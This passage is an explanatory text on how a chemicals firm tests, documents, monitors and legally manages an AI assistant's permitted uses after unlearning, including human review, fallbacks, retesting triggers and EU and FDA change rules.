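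The firm first tested safety answers on topics close to the forget set, where collateral damage is most likely. Nine harmful answers in 100 are enough to reject this group of topics without finishing the 2,995 tests that a 0.1% limit requires. The firm scores these questions separately because, if they make up only 5% of real safety questions, a 9% rate of harmful answers among them adds only about 0.45 percentage points to the overall rate.

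The firm found no failures in the other safety topics, but keeping them may still be unsafe. Their bound is almost ten times the limit, and the assistant may no longer be able to tell which questions belong to the damaged group.

In the database test, 12 of the 300 drafts contained an error that would have returned wrong stock figures. Analysts stopped all 12 during their normal work, without knowing which drafts belonged to a test. This secrecy matters because, as Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. They come to depend on the automation, tire of watching it or lose their own skills through lack of practice. Srivastava would give credit for human oversight only after evaluators plant errors and measure detection under a realistic workload.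 Catching all 12 errors is also weak evidence about the analysts alone, since analysts who miss 22% of errors would still catch all 12 about 5% of the time. The 0.99% bound therefore depends on the assistant's present error rate as well as on the review.

### The document

The firm can now write its envelope. Versions and dates are invented too.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Version | Assistant release 12: supplier's model of 3 September 2026, high reasoning setting, instructions 12, database tool 2.0. This document covers no other version. |
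| Permitted: contract summaries | English text files under 40 pages. A buyer reads each summary before use. |
| Permitted: database queries | Read-only access. An analyst checks and runs each query and handles no more than 40 drafts a day, as in the test. |
| Not permitted | Delivery bookings, until a fresh test with site codes succeeds. All laboratory-safety answers. |
| Limits | Harmful failures in at most 1% of instances for each permitted job, with 95% confidence for each job separately. The operations director set the limits on 7 September, before testing. |
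| Evidence | 0 harmful failures in 300 summaries and 0 in 300 reviewed queries, 14–25 September. Tests came from the logs of the previous three months, and people scored all of them. 90% of the summaries were complete and usable. |
| Removed knowledge | The supplier reports that this version does not give usable help with chemical weapons. The firm has not tested this. |
| Unlisted tasks | The assistant declines and names a person who can help. |
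| Monitoring | 50 fresh test tasks per permitted job each week, through the staff's own interface. Two harmful failures in one week suspend the job. An hourly check looks for changes in the model. |
| Fallback | Buyers read the contracts. Analysts write their own queries. Staff book deliveries through the ordinary form. Safety questions go to the data sheets and the duty chemist. |
| Events that void it | Any change to the model, settings or instructions voids all of it. A change to a tool, a new language or type of contract, or the end of human review voids the permission for the jobs affected. |
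| Authority and expiry | Signed by the operations director, who did not run the tests. Expires on 25 March 2027. |

The companion figure, for usable summaries, measures residual competence. The weekly trigger of two failures in 50 tests is a compromise between false alarms and missing a real rise in failures. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the trigger would cause a suspension by chance about once in 840 weeks, while a rise to 5% would cause one in about 72% of weeks.

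The fallback has to work when the firm needs it. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, recommends running a conventional, predictable system alongside an AI component and switching to it when risk rises. The ordinary booking form is that system for deliveries. The fallback for contracts is the buyers' own skill at summarising them, so buyers should sometimes summarise a contract themselves to keep in practice.

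### What to do with unlisted tasks

The firm's assistant declines anything that is not on the list, as the definition of an operating envelope requires. This also protects against damage that nobody has thought to look for. The restriction matters little to a firm with four well-defined jobs, but a lot to one that bought a general assistant so that staff could bring it new problems. Even a long list leaves gaps. In the earlier example of an open chat window, about 6% of requests fitted no listed family. Staff who meet refusals may paste the same request into an unapproved chatbot, which the firm has no evidence about.

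One argument for allowing unlisted tasks is that most of them resemble a listed one. An assistant that summarises supply contracts well can probably summarise a lease. The added risk may also be modest, since even a 10% rate of harmful failure on 6% of requests adds only 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. Some evidence supports this view. In unlearning experiments, damage tended to weaken with distance from the forget set, and in undamaged models, capability profiles predicted success on new tasks fairly well.

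This argument assumes that damage is smooth, so that good results on neighbouring tasks imply good results in between. The knowledge holes that researchers found in unlearned models are evidence against this, as is *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which compared 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The study shows that a good result on one measure can accompany a large drop on another. However, it compared different kinds of behaviour rather than neighbouring tasks, so it does not show that an assistant which handles supply contracts will fail on leases. The 0.6-point estimate is similarly fragile, because the 10% is a guess and the rare requests may be the dangerous ones.

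The firm can avoid much of this dispute by deciding whether to allow a task based on the harm a failure could do, rather than how likely a failure seems. It could let the assistant draft an unlisted text if the user can judge the result, the assistant takes no action with it, and the topic is far from the forget set. If the model has lost its sense of tone, it may then write a clumsy invitation to a retirement party, but this does no harm. Letting only 5% of staff try unlisted tasks would be a weaker safeguard. Srivastava argues that an exposure limit reduces the scale of harm but still leaves a way for it to happen. Where the possible consequences are severe, Srivastava would require a tested control outside the model that prevents the harm from happening that way.

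A firm that allows some unlisted tasks can also measure the risk they add. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will produce a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound holds at every point during testing, so the evaluator can check it repeatedly and stop when it falls below a limit chosen in advance. In its simplest form, the method assumes that inputs are independent and come from an unchanging source, but inputs from a damaged model's future users may not meet this assumption.

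### When to test again

Retesting everything after every change would make the envelope too much work to maintain. Srivastava proposes recording which components each piece of evidence depends on, and how strongly. If a component undergoes a major change, evidence that depends on it critically is no longer valid. Moderate dependence requires a new test, and slight dependence requires a human check. Smaller changes have milder effects. Under this scheme, the contract results would remain valid after a new version of the database tool is installed.

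The scheme works less well for the model, because the size of a change does not show how much damage it did. Earlier experiments found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can weaken safe behaviour, and a supplier might call that a minor update. The firm therefore treats every change to the weights as major, including its own fine-tuning, which could also cause relearning. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules do not cover many small changes adding up. The expiry date limits both this problem and the effect of gradual changes in what staff ask, but no calculation shows that six months is the right interval.

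### Legal duties after a change

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines a *substantial modification* as a change made after a system reaches the market or enters service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use if the provider determined and documented those changes in advance. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

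The firm's assistant probably falls outside the high-risk category, but the definition would be awkward to apply to unlearning. It may be unclear whether an unplanned change affects compliance until someone tests the changed system. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power as the criterion instead. A company that modifies such a model generally counts as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, but harmful fine-tuning can take far less.

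Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each. The FDA guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and the methods for developing and testing them, including acceptance criteria. A change outside the plan may need a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

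The chemicals firm could ask its supplier for a voluntary version of such a plan. The supplier would state which kinds of update it expects to make, which tests each must pass and how much notice customers will get. The firm would still have to test the system on its own jobs, because the supplier does not know what the firm's staff ask or what happens when an answer is wrong.
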